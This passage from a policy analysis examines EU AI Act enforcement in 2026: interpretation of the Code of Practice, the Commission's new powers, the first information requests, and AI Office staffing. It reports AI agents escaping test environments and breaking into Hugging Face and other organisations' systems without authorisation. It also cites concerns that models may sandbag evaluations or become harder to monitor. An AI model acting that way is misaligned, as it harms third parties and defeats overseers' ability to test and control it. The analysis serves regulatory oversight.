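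The study uses the ordinary methods of legal interpretation, looking at the literal meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related laws, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two principles of EU law: proportionality, under which a burden should not exceed what the aim requires, and *effet utile*, under which a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. It notes how the three Measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the analysis to set priorities for each Measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

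The methods can give different answers. Suppose a small developer's chief scientist runs research and, as at Cohere, also decides whether its products are safe. Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities but does not literally require four people. The surrounding text supports having a separate monitor who does not run research or products. So does the purpose, because a person who checks his own decisions provides little protection. Proportionality might still let a small company give the monitoring to, say, its finance chief or general counsel rather than create a new department. *Effet utile* would rule out an arrangement in which nobody could effectively object to the chief scientist.

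A checklist helps companies and the AI Office. Two companies can both write that "senior management oversees risk" and mean different things. If each has to identify who can delay a release and who that person reports to, the AI Office can compare the answers. But companies may learn to fill in the list without changing who holds power. The Chairs had worried about this kind of evasion when they removed the performance indicators. However, a false statement about who can stop a release is easier to expose than a vague one.

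The study does not change the Code's text, and it does not automatically become AI Office guidance because the Commission published it. A signatory could depart from the checklist and still fulfil Commitment 8 if its own arrangement achieved the same purpose. The AI Office could give the advice more weight by adopting it as guidance or by relying on it when questioning a signatory's Framework. Until then, a company that ignored the study would not break any commitment by doing so, but it should be ready to give the AI Office a good reason.

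The study's sources help show whether experience with the Code is being used to improve it. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to describe its allocation of responsibilities in its Framework, so by October 2026 the AI Office should have had real arrangements to compare. The abstract describes legal analysis and lessons from other industries, but no comparison of Frameworks. The need for clarification may have come up in discussions with signatories, which would be a modest form of learning from them. As far as the abstract describes its basis, though, the advice comes mostly from the law and from companies that do not develop AI.

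## Enforcement and the incidents of 2026 (August to December 2026)

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. In the weeks before, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, so the AI Office already had incidents to ask about when enforcement began.

### The new powers

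For a year the AI Office had relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses with companies how to improve their risk assessments and safeguards. On its help desk for the Act, the European Commission describes the dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office will continue them. Where they are not sufficient, it may now use formal powers:

| Power | What the Commission can do |
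|---|---|
| Information | Request documents and explanations, and interview staff during an investigation |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so |
| Risk reduction | Require safeguards, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Urgent measures | Keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach |
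| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports the power to interview staff, and dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) gives the €15 million figure.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedures for evaluations and fines. For an evaluation, the Commission can request as much access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure as the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider cannot learn from its logs what the Commission is looking for.

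In April, while the Commission was still drafting these rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) had argued that evaluators need more than the interface ordinary customers use. It cited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, which METR described as "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without the testers noticing. The final rules allow the kind of access the institute wanted, but only if the Commission asks for it.

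### Will companies be more candid?

A company now has more to lose from hiding a problem, but also from admitting one.

Providers are likely to give better information when the Commission can enforce their duty to provide it. When the Commission requests information, it must warn the provider that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risk a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can check an answer by testing the model, and employees can contradict the answer through a confidential whistleblower tool. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information.

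Experience with voluntary disclosure also supports this view. The AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the incidents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The opposite concern is that companies will write their Model Reports defensively. Every uncertainty, weak safeguard or condition of failure that a company lists could become evidence in a case against it, so its lawyers have reason to list few of them and word them narrowly. During the drafting, some respondents warned that legal departments might insist on approving safety research. The dialogues offer only limited protection, because the office that holds them also enforces the rules.

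OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, and before the Commission could fine them. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official to this effect. This is some evidence that companies can be open without the threat of a fine. But both companies later published the incidents themselves, so they probably lost little by telling the Commission first.

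Enforcement will probably improve companies' answers to factual questions, such as how many incidents occurred, because outsiders may be able to check them, but it may make companies less open about doubts and near misses, which outsiders might never discover. The Code requires little separate reporting of near misses, so the AI Office depends on companies to volunteer them. The Office could encourage this by promising to treat a weakness more leniently if the company discloses it.

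### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen posted about enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend, so Mondaq may have used the date of the announcement.

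More than 30 companies received requests, but the Commission did not name them at first. In October Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq counts more than 30 recipients for the copyright questions alone, but Virkkunen's figures fit the Commission's total better.

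The AI Office has not published the requests. The safety questions covered three subjects:

- the security of models, including against people inside the company and against AI systems
- evaluation by independent outsiders
- monitoring of models once they are on the market

Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

#### Signatories and non-signatories

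The first round included OpenAI and Anthropic, although both had signed the Code. For the copyright questions, according to Mondaq, the AI Office chose companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in its informal dialogues.

Mätzler takes the requests to mean that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". This would make the Code the standard for non-signatories too, as the Commission's advice on gap analyses had already implied. No public record shows whether the AI Office asked signatories and non-signatories different questions or accepted shorter answers from signatories.

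#### What the requests reveal about the AI Office's reading

The question about outside evaluators is the most informative because Article 55 does not specify who should evaluate a model, while the Code's Safety and Security chapter normally requires independent outside evaluators. If the AI Office also asked non-signatories this question, it was treating part of the Code as a likely way to comply with the Act.

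According to TVN24, Virkkunen said the AI Office had also sent the companies guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model. She said models had become so advanced that evaluating them took expertise and enough time. The AI Office had discussed both outside evaluation and monitoring at its July meetings, so the requests covered subjects on which it was already developing its position.

Companies received this guidance with requests that outsiders cannot read, so it is less open than a formal update of the Code.

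### Follow-up to December 2026

In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the technology news site Heise.

By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to Uuk, who summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, it wanted to know:

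- how many incidents had happened
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggested

The last question overlaps with Measure 7.5, which already requires companies to report such changes. A complete and current Model Report might therefore have contained some of the information the AI Office was asking for. The Reports may not yet have been due, they may have been too general, or the Commission may have wanted formal answers to something it partly knew. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

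As of early December, there was no public record of the Commission opening proceedings towards a fine, ordering an evaluation or restricting a model under the Act. In their open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with steps ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups had also urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Four months of questions without a formal case is not unusually slow for a new regulator, especially one that must first establish whether the law applies.

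The Commission also has a political reason for caution. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another EU law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". No source shows that this influenced the AI Office's decisions.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the chapter

In mid-July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models left the closed environment in which the company was testing it, went onto the internet, and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. At the end of July, Anthropic reported that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without authorisation during tests. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies in a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the Google case and legal experts' doubts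 about how far the Commission's powers reach.

All three companies had signed the Code. The incidents combine cyber offence and loss of control, two of the four risks that every signatory must assess, so the Chairs had chosen relevant risks. It is less clear whether the chapter's detailed rules fit the incidents.

#### Incident reports

A break-in by a company's own model fits Commitment 9's category of serious cybersecurity breaches well, so the initial report would be due within five days. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach, but officials did not say when, or whether it used the serious-incident template. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline or considered its message a report under the Code. They cannot tell this about Anthropic either.

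The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained at the end of July that Europe's response to the breach had been "silence". That was a fair description of what the public had heard, but the Commission was by then in contact with OpenAI and knew more than the public did.

#### Models still in testing

A harder problem is that the agents were in a test environment, while the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". One of them, Brando Benifei, helped lead the negotiations on the Act. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied in the same article that the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control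 that affects the EU's internal market.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports the members of Parliament, since it excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. But the exclusion would not cover a model that a company tests while already selling it in the EU. According to etailment, the Commission declined to tell journalists which model versions were involved and whether they were available in the EU. The case for enforcement may depend largely on those two facts. On Regnier's reading, it also matters whether the incidents affected the EU, and the Commission was still asking about that in November.

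The Code makes the position clearer for signatories. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents over a model's whole life cycle, and Measure 4.2 applies to the decision to continue developing a model as well as to its release. Signatories therefore accepted duties for models in testing, however a court would interpret the Act. The AI Office can rely on those duties when it asks questions, but a fine would still require a breach of the Act.

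#### Model Reports and security

The effect on Model Reports also depends on whether a model was on the market. If OpenAI had justified releasing one of the models partly by arguing that the model could not carry out such an attack alone, the breach would have undermined that justification, and OpenAI would have had to update the model's Report. An unreleased model would have no Report to update, but its first Report would have to address the breach. Neither OpenAI nor the AI Office has said publicly whether any Model Report changed.

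The incidents may also expose a gap in the security rules. The isolated environments in the chapter's appendix are meant to stop a model from copying itself out. But a model can attack someone else's computers without copying itself, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face could happen even if the company responsible for the model had satisfied that control. The chapter's main protection against such an attack is the general duty to assess loss of control and add appropriate safeguards. A more specific rule on isolating models during dangerous tests would be an obvious candidate for guidance or a formal update.

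#### Calls to change the Code

No official, signatory or Chair is known to have publicly called for changes to the Code because of the breach. The Commission held that the existing rules were sufficient, and Regnier called them "fully fit for purpose". One official said the incidents showed the importance of monitoring by developers, which the chapter already requires.

Others asked for action outside the Code. The members of Parliament criticised the Commission for shelving liability rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies responsible for harm. The open letter to EU leaders called for full enforcement of the Code as it stands. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Soares does not report any proposal from the three to amend the Code.

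The AI Office used the incidents as a reason to ask companies what they had changed. If several companies describe the same improvement, the office could recommend it to all signatories. By early December it had not published any such guidance citing the breach.

### The AI Office's capacity to use the answers

Public figures for the AI Office's staff differ. Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). AP reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people. The New Indian Express later gave a total of about 125. The sources may have counted different groups, such as staff in post and planned positions.

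By any of these counts, the safety unit probably has far fewer than the 100 people the Chairs wanted. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Benifei also thinks the Office is understaffed. Forty people can manage about ten sets of answers on safety, but the unit also has to read Model Reports, hold dialogues and prepare evaluations.

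#### Outside expertise

The AI Office can draw on the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began. The Commission can appoint Panel members as evaluators without a public call. It has also made Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

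The AI Office can hire contractors for other work. Its call for tenders on AI safety includes a part on evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission. Agents were central to the Hugging Face breach, so this work could help the AI Office judge whether a company's explanation is convincing. Evaluators must be independent, and the Commission looks at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it reduces the choice of experts because many experienced testers have worked for developers.

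The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, but these are of little use without access to the model. The New Indian Express reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, following US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. European law can require a company to provide access, but if US law forbids the company to export the model, it may have to break one of the two laws.

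#### Lessons across companies

The AI Office appears to combine what it learns. On 16 November 2026 it presented an overview of technological developments to the Advisory Forum, a body of stakeholders that advises the Commission. The overview covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Two days later the AI Board also discussed technological developments.

No public summary of lessons from the companies' answers, incident reports or Model Reports has been found. Regnier declined to give details of what the companies had provided. Confidentiality prevents the AI Office from publishing the answers themselves, but not from describing in general terms which safeguards failed and which worked. A summary of the 2026 incidents would reveal less than usual about who was involved, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already disclosed their own incidents.
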